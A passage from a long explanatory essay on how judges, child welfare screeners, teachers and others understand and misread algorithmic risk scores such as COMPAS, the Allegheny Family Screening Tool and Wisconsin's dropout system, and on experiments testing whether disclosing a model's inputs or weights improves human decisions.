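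Those missing inputs are also the main limit on the findings about age. Stevenson and Slobogin had no information on work or education, which the score uses. Young people are more likely to be unemployed, so some of the apparent effect of age may be due to unemployment. Their seven factors also left out age at first arrest, another input, which is tied to current age because an 18-year-old can't have been first arrested any later than 18. They reply that young people get much higher scores either way, so it makes little practical difference whether age works directly or through something related to it. That is reasonable if the question is who gets high scores, but a judge who wants to know why James scored high would still need to know whether it was because of his age or his lack of a job.

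The 57% describes how much of the difference between people's scores age explains, not how much of any one person's score comes from age. If every defendant in Broward County had been 25, age would have explained none of the variation, even though the formula was the same. The figure is also easy to misread. *Breaking open the "black box"* (Sawyer, 2018), a summary for the Prison Policy Initiative, attributes "roughly 60% of the risk score" to age.

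Stevenson and Slobogin also found that 18-year-olds had violence scores on average twice as high as 40-year-olds. But that ratio depends on their choice to add five points to each score to make the negative raw scores positive. If the two averages on their scale were 3.6 and 1.8, for example, adding ten points instead of five would make them 8.6 and 6.8, and the younger group's average would be only about a quarter higher. The choice doesn't affect the shares of variation, or the finding that scores fall most steeply between 18 and 30.

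### When the weight of age is public

Other instruments publish their points, so nobody has to reconstruct them. Stevenson and Slobogin compared how many points an 18-year-old gets over an otherwise similar 50-year-old with how many points each instrument gives for a particular criminal record:

| Instrument | Points for being 18 and not 50 | Points for a criminal record | The record |
|---|---|---|---|
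| Federal, after conviction (PCRA) | 2 | 2 | Three to six prior arrests |
| Federal, before trial (PTRA) | 2 | 2 | Five or more felony convictions |
| Static-99, for male sex offenders | 2 | 1 | Any prior violent, non-sexual conviction |
| Virginia, fraud and larceny | 21 | 15 | Three or more adult felony convictions |
| Virginia, drugs | 8 | 5 | Three adult felony convictions |
| Virginia, sex offences | 12 | 8 | Two or more felony arrests and up to three misdemeanour arrests |
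| PSA | 2 | 2 | Three or more violent convictions |

The table compares age with only one item from a person's record. On the PSA's new-arrest scale, someone with three violent convictions may also get points for missed hearings and earlier jail sentences, so a long record can still outweigh youth. Some instruments don't use age directly, including the widely known LSI-R and the tools that Ohio and Indiana use for community supervision.

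Virginia's instrument is public, according to the article *Assessing Risk*, yet many judges surveyed there admitted knowing little about it. Stevenson and Slobogin add that a list of inputs could be falsely reassuring. A judge who reads that age is one of many factors may conclude that age can't matter much.

Stevenson and Slobogin therefore propose telling the judge which three factors contributed most to each defendant's score. For James, these would be his age, the pending charge and the missed court date. For Carl, they would be the current violent charge, his earlier violent convictions and his time in prison. But if the score is the COMPAS violence score, Carl's current charge shouldn't be included, because the two don't list it among that score's inputs. They may have been thinking of instruments in general. If it was a mistake, it was the same one that Rudin suspected judges of making,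 and two experts made it just after analyzing the score.

### What happened to young defendants in Virginia

If Stevenson and Slobogin are right, introducing a risk score that depends heavily on age should make sentences for young people harsher. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia introduced such a score. Most of the details are in their 2019 working paper of the same title.

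In July 2002, Virginia began using a risk score across the state for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The score predicts a new felony conviction within three years. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier adult imprisonments added only 9. If the total was low enough, an officer ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet, but the score itself was on a later page. The alternative was probation or, for people facing prison, possibly a shorter time in jail.

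The recommendation for an alternative punishment influenced sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared people whose scores were just above the cutoff with people just below it, who should otherwise be much alike. Those just above the cutoff, who did not get the recommendation, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But judges often disregarded the recommendation, giving an alternative punishment to only 44% of the people recommended for one.

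To find the effect on young people, defined as those under 23, the researchers compared the two years before the score arrived with the two years after. Sentences might have changed for other reasons during that time, so they used defendants who weren't eligible for a score as a comparison:

*effect on the young = (change for eligible young people − change for eligible older people) − (change for ineligible young people − change for ineligible older people)*

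By this calculation, the score made young people 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older people, and made their sentences about 12% longer. When Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Online Appendix*, repeated the calculation with different periods and comparison groups, the increase in the chance of incarceration stayed between 3.9 and 4.9 points. The increase in sentence length was less certain, and with only two years of data could have been due to chance.

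The increase would have been much larger if judges had always followed the score. In a simulation in which they did, the gap in incarceration between young and older people grew by 15 points. In other versions of the simulation, reported in the appendix, it grew by about 8 to 16 points, depending on what a judge who follows the score would do with low-risk people facing prison. The working paper gives two figures for the simulated growth in the sentence-length gap, 53% in one place and 45% in another.

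Judges kept the actual increase smaller by departing from the score in favour of young defendants. Among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get an alternative punishment. Their sentences were also about 23% shorter than those of older defendants before the same judge. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges had aims other than preventing crime, in keeping with a long tradition of leniency towards young offenders.

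### Did the judges know that age had raised the score?

A judge might have discounted a young person's score because she knew about the 13 points, but she could have made the same decision without ever having seen them, because she was used to being lenient with young people. The researchers' figures suggest that judges were already lenient in this way before the score was introduced, when 73% of eligible defendants under 23 went to jail or prison, compared with about 80% of all eligible defendants. Part of that gap may exist because young people have had less time to build up a criminal record.

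The same problem affects comparisons of people with equal scores. A 20-year-old gets 13 points for his age, so an older man with the same total must usually have more points from something else, such as earlier prison terms. A judge who looked only at the two records might give the 20-year-old a lighter sentence, even if she had no particular sympathy for young people and knew nothing about the formula. Stevenson and Doleac reduced this problem by comparing people with the same recommended sentence, which partly reflects their records, but may not have removed it.

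The 4-point increase doesn't show that judges didn't know how much age counted, either. Judges who didn't know may have taken an unticked box as a bad sign about the defendant himself. But the increase could also have come from judges who knew, concluded that youth predicts new crimes more strongly than they had thought, and deliberately gave more weight to danger.

The study also does not directly test whether a risk label suggests bad character. The judges saw no "high risk" label on the cover sheet, only a box with or without a tick, and the defendants had no violent convictions. An unticked box implies much less about someone's character than the words "high risk of violence".

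Even so, relying on a score doesn't seem to make judges abandon their leniency toward young people. Stevenson and Doleac looked at the judges whose sentences responded most to the recommendation. Young people's sentences rose about as much in those courts as they did statewide, and far less than they would have if judges had always followed the score.

Judges outside Virginia may be less lenient towards young people. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies of age and sentencing, 57% of which found that younger people got longer sentences. Where judges aren't lenient towards the young, a hidden weight on age could do more harm. Some of the leniency in Virginia may also have come from prosecutors, because most felony convictions there follow guilty pleas and prosecutors could see the risk assessment while they negotiated.

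People in their late twenties would provide a better test of what judges knew. Stevenson and Doleac note that the tradition of leniency doesn't extend to them, yet someone of 29 still got the full 13 points. If judges who usually followed the recommendation treated defendants of 29 and 31 with similar records alike, even when only the older one had a tick in the box, that would suggest they had noticed how age affected the score, since sympathy for youth would be an unlikely explanation.

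## Do professionals outside the courts make the same mistake?

Researchers have come closer to recording what child welfare workers think goes into a risk score than what judges think. Child abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used a risk score since August 2016. One research team sat beside them and asked how they thought it worked. Schools, hospitals and the police have also used scores that are easy to misread, but there is less evidence about what their users believed.

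### A child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania

A call screener at the hotline talks to the caller and looks up the family in county records. The screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns the records into a score from 1 to 20, and then recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision, but must go through an override procedure to turn away a report that scores 18 or more.

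In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied nine screeners and four supervisors during two visits to the office. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and watched two of the supervisors make 14 decisions. They asked the workers to think aloud as they decided, and interviewed all 13.

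The county publishes documentation about the tool online, but it deliberately told its staff very little. The designers feared that workers who knew the formula would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Most workers therefore knew very little about how the tool worked, even after using it for years. One screener asked the interviewer which facts the tool used.

The workers tried to work out what the score took into account. Screeners bet on what a score would be before they ran the tool, and colleagues discussed surprising scores across the office. Some workers also ran the tool twice on the same report, once with a family member and once without, to see how much that person changed the score. A judge who sees only a printed score can't do this. But adding a person changes several inputs at once, such as the number of adults and any criminal record, so the workers could tell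 which person raised the score but not which fact about that person was responsible.

Kawakami and colleagues compared the workers' beliefs with the documentation:

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports about a family raise the score | They do |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people on the report raise the score | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raise it, but more children lower it |
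| More contact with public services raises the score | Records of drug or alcohol problems raise it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lower it slightly, and welfare benefits have not counted since November 2018 |
| The type of allegation has little effect (some workers) | It has counted since 2018, in broad categories |

The workers had identified most of the main inputs. When they were wrong, they had usually generalised too far or got the direction of a weight backwards, as with the number of children. The researchers could not tell how well the workers judged the size of each weight.

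The allegation in the call is the nearest equivalent to the seriousness of the crime. The designers added it to the model in 2018 at workers' request, but only as a category such as "neglect" or "caregiver substance abuse". Some workers knew that the category counted, while others were unsure or thought it mattered little. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect, then added allegations of neglect and drug use to a truancy case and saw the score go up.

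This is the reverse of the mistake that Rudin suspected judges of making, and it risks double counting. This risk was probably small, because a category like "neglect" captures little of what a caller describes, and the workers were mostly weighing the details. The belief may also have been out of date. Four of the nine screeners had been in the job for at least five years, and anyone who learned about the tool before 2018 would have been right to believe it then.

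A worker who knew that the allegation type counted toward the score was careful not "to go super crazy on allegations" when filling in the form, to avoid raising the score unfairly. The county had kept the formula from its staff in the hope of preventing this kind of adjustment.

The workers used what they knew about a family to decide how far to trust the score. They overrode one high score because it seemed to come from including a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case, they investigated despite a low score because a relative who seemed dangerous was visiting, and the tool had no information about the visit. They also discounted repeated reports from parents who were fighting over custody. The tool had counted those reports correctly, but in that family they were poor evidence of danger to the child.

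### When the score itself was wrong

A software fault shows how the workers coped with wrong scores. After the tool's launch, some of its inputs reached the formula with the wrong values, often zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

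The screeners did respond to the tool. Before it was introduced, they sent for investigation 58% of the reports that it would have placed in its top category, where turning a report away needs a supervisor's approval. Afterwards they sent 71%. But they didn't blindly follow scores that were wrong. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After investigating, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports and 15% of the others. Caseworkers don't see the score, so their decisions are a reasonable check on the screeners'.

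The workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They clearly did so only at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all reports shown in the top category and 57% of those wrongly placed there.

They didn't need to understand the formula to do any of this. They had the caller's account and the family's records, which included the correct values of facts the software had got wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the staff had learned to judge reports before the tool existed, and wonder whether newer workers would do as well. When Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without a score. Extra information isn't always enough. The radiologists who had patients' histories were, on average, no more accurate with an AI's estimates than without them.

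The workers also reduced the racial gap that the scores alone would have produced. If the county had investigated every child whom the tool rated high risk, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children in the cases where staff had a choice, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the workers actually investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

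It is less clear that the workers were more accurate than the tool. In the researchers' first analysis, the tool alone would have been right more often than the workers (51.0% against 46.5%). After the county sent them a new dataset, the workers were right slightly more often (50.4% against 48.4%), and the researchers no longer conclude that either was more accurate.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the same research, quotes a worker who thought that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with a family's present situation. That may be true of a particular family, but an old prison record could still predict a child's removal across families in general. If it does, the worker is underestimating the risk, though they might still reasonably decide that such an old record doesn't justify an investigation.

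Some workers also followed scores they thought were wrong. They had heard that managers discussed how often staff overrode the tool, and they didn't want to be accused of ignoring it. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, but changed one in front of the researchers after seeing a high score. A score can therefore affect a worker's decision for reasons that have little to do with what the worker thinks it takes into account.

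### Race and income in Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system used more than 40 facts, including test scores, race, gender, family income and statistics about the school, to estimate each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools received a list with a colour beside each student's name, green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high.

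Many people, including school administrators and teachers, didn't know that Wisconsin's dropout algorithm used race or a student's eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, a sign of low family income, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). The article summarises an investigation by the news organisation The Markup. Its claim is a general journalistic statement about school staff, so it is weaker evidence than the observations in Allegheny County.

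A teacher who thinks a red label reflects only grades and attendance may think worse of a student who got it partly because their family is poor. This resembles Stevenson and Slobogin's worry about young defendants. A counsellor who knows the family is poor could make the opposite mistake and count the poverty again.

Telling staff that the system used race might not have improved their estimates. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade students with what happened to them. The system was too pessimistic about nearly everyone, but especially about white students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80%, it predicted a chance of about 35% for white students and about 60% for the others. A teacher who learned that race was an input might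 assume that the system exaggerated the risk for Black students and take their red labels less seriously. If Black students follow the pattern for non-white students as a group, she would be adjusting in the wrong direction.

The colours were also easy to misunderstand in other ways. Nearly 70% of students with a red label graduated on time, compared with 83% of those with a yellow one and 97% of those with a green one. A red label therefore didn't mean that a student would probably fail to graduate. Although the system had "dropout" in its name, it predicted whether students would graduate within the expected four years, so a student who took five would have counted the same as one who left.

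Even a teacher who knew all the inputs could have misjudged how much a label depended on the individual student. Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about schools and districts predicted graduation almost as well as the full set of inputs, and that within a school, a student's own test scores, race and gender were only weakly related to graduation. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Someone who knew only a student's school could have predicted much of the label, even though a red label beside a name looks like a judgement about that student.

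To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students just above and just below the cutoffs. A red label instead of a yellow one raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. The Markup (2023) reported the same research more negatively, as a failure to find the expected benefit. It also quoted a civil rights lawyer as saying that a government may use race only if doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is hard to argue for a label that doesn't help.

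Staff misunderstandings are only one possible reason for a weak effect. The state recommended that schools start with the students labeled red but did not require it, and nobody systematically recorded what help those students received.

### Gang membership in Chicago

The Chicago police used a score called the Strategic Subject List to estimate a person's chance of being involved in a shooting, as victim or attacker. The city's public description listed gang affiliation as one of its inputs. In 2017 Jeff Asher and Rob Arthur analysed nearly 400,000 published scores for the *New York Times* and found that gang affiliation hardly affected them, while youth raised them a great deal. Someone who relied on the public description could therefore have known which inputs the score used but been badly wrong about how much each one mattered. The analysis didn't test what police officers believed.

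An officer could also misunderstand what the score predicts, because a high score might belong to someone likely to be shot rather than someone likely to shoot. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated an early version of the list and found that people on it were no less likely to become victims of a shooting, but were more likely to be arrested for one. The police stopped using the list in 2019.

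### Scores that predict something else

The best-known mistake about a risk score in health care concerned what the score predicted, not its inputs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, but the health systems used it as a measure of how ill the patient was. The paper found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

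The health system spends less on Black patients who are equally ill, so cost and illness differ. For example, two people might have equally severe diabetes, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $7,000. A perfect forecast of cost would rank the second person lower, although both need the same care. A doctor who knew every input and weight could still mistake that ranking for a ranking of illness.

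According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that the bias fell by 84% when the researchers changed what the algorithm predicted, so that it no longer relied on predicted cost alone.

This evidence shows how health systems used the score, but it doesn't prove that anyone misunderstood what the score predicted. Some administrators may have known that it predicted cost and thought cost was a fair substitute for need. In that case they misunderstood how cost relates to illness, and a clearer label on the score would not have corrected them.

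Allegheny County's tool also predicts something different from what its users mainly want to know. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says the tool predicts safety problems so serious that a judge orders the child's removal from home within two years. Screeners mainly want to know whether the child is safe now. Several people Kawakami and colleagues interviewed understood the difference, and some gave the score little weight because of it. But one supervisor worried that screeners might read "risk" as immediate danger.

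One screener made the more basic objection that an investigation itself raises the chance of removal, because only the agency can have a child removed. The target therefore measures both what the agency will do and what will happen to the child.

Allegheny County's own *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, which describes the tool as still in use, is imprecise about what the score predicts. It says the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". A child can suffer harm that never comes before a judge, so a screener who learned the target from this page would have it slightly wrong.

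### Which mistakes could users correct?

The table includes mistakes that researchers observed in users and others that the scores merely made likely:

| Score | Mistake | Concerns | Did users make up for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | The allegation doesn't count | Input | They weighed the allegation themselves, at some risk of double counting |
| Allegheny | More children raise the score | Weight | Not known |
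| Allegheny | The score measures immediate danger | Target | Some knew better and gave the score little weight |
| Wisconsin | Race and family income don't count | Inputs | Not known |
| Chicago | Gang membership counts heavily | Weight | Not known |
| Health care | The score measures illness | Target | Not enough to remove the disparity |

Outside information is most useful for catching errors that affect only some cases. A screener who reads a long history of abuse in the records and then sees a score of 4 has a reason to distrust that score, whatever she believes about the formula. When a formula predicts the wrong thing, the error is harder to notice, because it can distort thousands of scores without making any one of them look absurd. A doctor might see that one very ill patient has scored too low and arrange help for her, but researchers had to compare many patients to find that the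 scores understated illness among Black patients in general.

The good decisions in Allegheny County are only partly reassuring about judges. Screeners who think the score ignores the allegation have good reason to study the allegation closely, but a judge who makes the omission error has less reason to study the police report.

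## Does knowing a model's rules correct the mistake?

Rudin proposes correcting the omission error by replacing opaque models with interpretable ones, whose rules users can read and apply. She argues that with a transparent model, a judge could see that the risk score doesn't include the seriousness of the crime, and would know to add it. Rudin also raises the possibility of a legal rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

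Such a rule would do little if accurate models had to be complicated. Rudin writes that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and earlier arrests, though many people believe that accuracy requires complexity. Her main example is a three-rule model that she compares with COMPAS.

### A risk model in three rules

The model comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches records for if-then patterns. From the records of Broward County, Florida, it produced the following list. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits:

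1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 22 with three prior offences is charged with armed robbery. He is too old for the first rule but fits the second, so the model predicts an arrest. It would make the same prediction if the charge were shoplifting. A man of 35 with no record who is charged with murder fits none of the rules, so the model predicts no arrest. A judge who works through two cases like these can see that the charge is not an input.

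A judge who can read the model's rules can also find reasons to object to them. For a woman with three prior offences, the model predicts no arrest at 20, an arrest at 22 and no arrest at 24. It is hard to believe that anyone's risk rises and falls like that. A judge who saw only the words "high risk" beside the 22-year-old's name would not see this pattern.

According to Rudin, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions in the Broward County data. If so, the long COMPAS questionnaire bought no extra accuracy there. But even a model this short is easy to describe wrongly. Rudin's text says that it involves only age and the number of past crimes, although the first rule also depends on sex. (Her table comparing the two models does mention gender, as optional.)

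### What a missing fact might still be worth

A judge who sees that the charge is missing doesn't learn why. CORELS looks for the list that makes this total as small as possible:

*share of past cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules*

The number λ (lambda) sets how much an extra rule must reduce errors to be included. If λ is 0.01, a new rule has to reduce errors by at least 1% of all cases, or 10 in every 1,000. If five defendants in 1,000 face a murder charge, a rule about murder could correct at most five predictions, so the algorithm would leave it out even if it were always right. The charge may therefore be missing because it doesn't help to predict arrests, because it is too rare to justify a rule, or because nobody included it in the algorithm's data.

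The list also gives only a yes or no prediction of arrest, not a probability. A judge needs a starting probability to add a fact using the odds calculation, so in this respect the list is as hard to combine with outside information as the black boxes Rudin criticises.

Another of her examples is better suited to the job. It is a *scoring system*, a short table of points, which an algorithm called RiskSLIM produced to predict arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for being 18 to 24 at release and one for having at least two prior arrests. There are further points for other facts about past arrests, and people of 40 or over lose a point. Each total has its own probability:

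| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the invented example of the defendant with a gun, the gun had a likelihood ratio of 2.25, so it would be worth slightly less than one point on this scale. For someone with a score of 1, it would raise the estimated probability from 50% to 69%, while a full point would raise it to 73.1%. A judge who knows the table can therefore ask, for example, whether the gun matters as much as being under 25, but she still needs court records to answer that.

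### From reading the rules to deciding better

Rudin's argument contains three claims about people: that they learn from a transparent model which facts it uses, that they then add the facts it leaves out, and that their decisions improve as a result. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true. In the passage about judges, Rudin argues from how the models work, not from experiments with people.

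Much of the experimental evidence comes from people estimating the prices of homes. This task is very different from making decisions in court, but it is practical to study because many people know something about house prices and researchers can compare the estimates with the actual sale prices.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the largest of these studies, reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model. They always saw eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway.

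The researchers gave participants a model that used either all eight facts about an apartment or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw how many dollars the model added or subtracted for each fact, while others saw the model as a black box. For nearly every apartment, all the versions gave the same price, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

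In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, four of the five groups guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The fifth group estimated the prices without a model.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were much better than the others at guessing its predictions. This suggests that people can learn a model's rules by reading them, at least when the rules are very short.

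The eight-input model had the opposite result. People who saw all eight weights were the worst of the four groups at guessing the model's prediction, worse even than people who saw no weights. The researchers hadn't predicted this and noticed it only after the experiment, but it happened again in their second experiment, which had 750 new participants and prices reduced to typical American levels. Some of the individual weights may have been confusing. For example, the model lowered its price estimate for each additional room, to allow for the overlap between rooms and bedrooms.

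The PSA has nine inputs, so it is closer in length to the eight-input model than to the two-input one. Its points are small whole numbers rather than dollar amounts, which should make them easier to follow. Still, a judge with the full scoring table may not be able to predict a particular defendant's score.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the first experiment tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom, which is far too much.

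This is close to the situation Rudin describes. Anyone looking at the two-input model could see that it left out bedrooms, and the number of bedrooms was on the screen. If seeing a model's rules helps people account for what it leaves out, the people who saw the rules should have lowered the price the most.

People who saw the model's weights lowered its price less than people with the black box did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same in the second experiment. For the other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not clearly differ in how far they moved from the model's price, though those who saw the weights made larger errors.

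The black-box groups, who couldn't see the model's rules, guessed too low when predicting its price for the apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers infer that these people wrongly assumed the model would take the odd layout into account, though nobody asked the participants directly. This looks very like the mistake that Rudin suspects judges of making.

Yet the people who did not know the rules made better final estimates of the price. The researchers think there were two reasons. With no weights to study, these people were more likely to notice the strange layout. They had also already made a low guess, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just written down. Those who knew the rules had correctly predicted that the model would give a high price, and their own estimates then stayed close to that prediction.

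So knowing the rules improved people's beliefs about the model but made their estimates worse. Two further experiments help to explain this. In one, 999 people priced every apartment before they heard there was a model. They then saw the model's price beside their first estimate and could revise that estimate. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the bad predictions about as well as people who didn't.

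The final experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-input model and didn't ask participants to guess its prediction. When they reached an unusual apartment, half of them saw a message in red that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to consider it. Without the message, participants who saw the model's weights did worse than those who didn't, as before. With it, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

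These results suggest that the weights did harm by distracting people from the apartment. A judge studying a table of points could similarly miss a detail on the fourth page of a police report, such as an earlier threat to the same victim, though she is unlikely to overlook a murder charge. If the experiments are a guide, writing down her own view of the case before looking at the score would help her.

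It is also unclear how much the black-box groups knew. Before starting, all participants with a model had to answer a question about how many facts it used, so even the black-box groups knew something about its inputs. The comparison therefore mainly tested the effect of showing the weights.

For ordinary apartments, seeing the short model made no difference to how closely people followed it. In the first experiment, people who saw it reported slightly more confidence in it than others reported in the eight-input black box (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), but they moved just as far from its predictions. On average, they would have done better to copy the model exactly. If judges behave the same way, learning a score's rules will not stop them from making adjustments that make their predictions worse.

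In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the weights of the two-input model began to give first estimates close to the model's price before they had seen that price. They had apparently learned how much the model added for each bathroom and square foot, and were applying the same rule themselves. A judge who learns that a score depends on age and criminal record might likewise begin to assess defendants by those two factors, which would make her own opinion a less independent check on the score.

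### Telling people what the model lacks

A designer can point out what a model leaves out, instead of printing its rules and leaving users to notice the gap. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested this with 664 people in the United States in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. Participants estimated the prices of 24 houses in Ames, Iowa, without being told where the houses were. They learned the real price after each of the first twelve estimates, but not after the rest.

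Everyone saw eight facts about each house and a prediction from a model that used only five of them. The researchers had withheld three useful facts from the model: a rating of the house's materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms, and the type of heating. One group heard nothing about this. A second group read at the start which three facts the model lacked. A third group read the same notice and also saw the three facts highlighted for every house, with a reminder that they might want to consider them.

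Participants with a lot of experience browsing homes for sale tended to disregard the model and rely on their own reading of the facts, but the constant reminders made them more likely to combine the model's price with the three missing facts. The reminders also led less experienced participants to give more weight to the rating of materials, the most informative of the three.

One experienced participant in this group said they assumed the model was "taking an average stance" on facts missing from its inputs, then moved the price up or down from there. A judge who did the same would raise a risk estimate when the circumstances of a crime were unusually bad and lower it when they were unusually mild. This is a good method because it avoids the one-sided adjustment that makes estimates too high on average.

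But neither the single notice nor the constant reminders reliably changed how accurate the estimates were. All three groups came closer to the real price than the model alone did, by about $17,500 without any notice, $15,600 with the single notice and $20,200 with the constant reminders. Among less experienced people, the single notice increased the errors. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it made these participants aware that something was missing without helping them to use it, so they changed their estimates in unhelpful ways.

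Some people also took the notice as a reason to ignore the model. An experienced participant who had read it at the start said that the predictions were no help at all, especially as they lacked information. A judge who reads a notice that a score leaves out the present offence might likewise conclude that the score is worthless, when it may still be a good summary of everything else.

Knowing what a model leaves out can also lead people to adjust for a fact that would barely improve its predictions. On its own, the type of heating was one of the best predictors of a house's price. But adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the other facts already provided most of the same information. During the practice round, less experienced participants who had read that the model lacked the type of heating tried to use it, but they stopped after seeing enough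 real prices.

The same could happen with COMPAS. Judges who are told that the violence score omits the present offence could adjust for it, even though Northpointe says that including it wouldn't improve the prediction. Participants in the housing study could learn from twelve quick corrections, but judges get slow feedback or none.

The feedback may also explain why the notices helped so little. Even people who had read no notice learned from the practice round to use the number of bathrooms and the rating of materials, so they had little left to learn from one. They also had only eight facts to look through. A judge who has a thick file and gets little feedback could learn more from a notice, but could also misapply it in more ways.

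### When people average

Disclosure worked most clearly in a study of sales forecasts. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people online to predict demand for 20 products. Participants saw an algorithm's predictions and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

The researchers expected people to fall into a habit that they call *naïve advice-weighting*. A person with this habit forms an estimate, looks at the algorithm's, and settles on a point between the two:

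*final estimate = w × algorithm's estimate + (1 − w) × own estimate*

The trouble is that *w* stays the same from case to case. A sensible person would move further from the algorithm's prediction when she had relevant information that it didn't use, and stay close to it when she didn't.

Suppose a judge thinks that two defendants each have a 60% chance of re-arrest, while the score puts both at 30%. Her reason is the gun for the first man, which the formula doesn't use, and three earlier convictions for the second, which the formula has already counted. If she splits the difference, her estimate is 45% for both. The gun has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, so the right estimate for the first man is 49%, and she has followed the score slightly too closely. The right estimate for the second man is still 30%, because she has no new information about him, so she should have followed the score much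 more closely in his case.

Participants did tend to average in this way, which increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used. Participants then became better at choosing when to depart from its predictions, and their errors fell by 25%.

A third experiment tried to change people's procedure, steering them away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only on the basis of their private information. Errors fell by 34%. For the judge, this would mean starting from 30% for both men and asking what she knows about each that the formula leaves out.

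This supports Rudin's view that people can use outside information better when they know what a model contains. But it gives less support to replacing black boxes, because Balakrishnan and colleagues found that knowing the inputs helped even when the algorithm was still a black box. A company could publish a complete list of inputs, keep its weights secret and still give its users much of this benefit. Sales forecasting is also simpler than deciding bail in that the forecaster only has to predict a number, while a judge must also decide how bad a mistake would be.

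### Inputs, weights and omissions

The studies tested different kinds of disclosure, which may be why their results differ. The example in the second column is what each kind would tell a judge about the COMPAS violence score:

| What users learn | Example | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts the model uses | Age, age at first arrest, history of violence, work and education, history of noncompliance | Balakrishnan and colleagues | Errors fell by 25% |
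| The facts and their weights | The same list, with the value of each *w* | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | People could predict the short model, but corrected its worst mistake less |
| Which relevant facts the model lacks | "This score does not use the present offence" | Holstein and colleagues | People combined information differently, with no reliable gain in accuracy |

The studies used different tasks, and none compared all three kinds of disclosure, so the table does not show that a bare list of inputs is the best choice.

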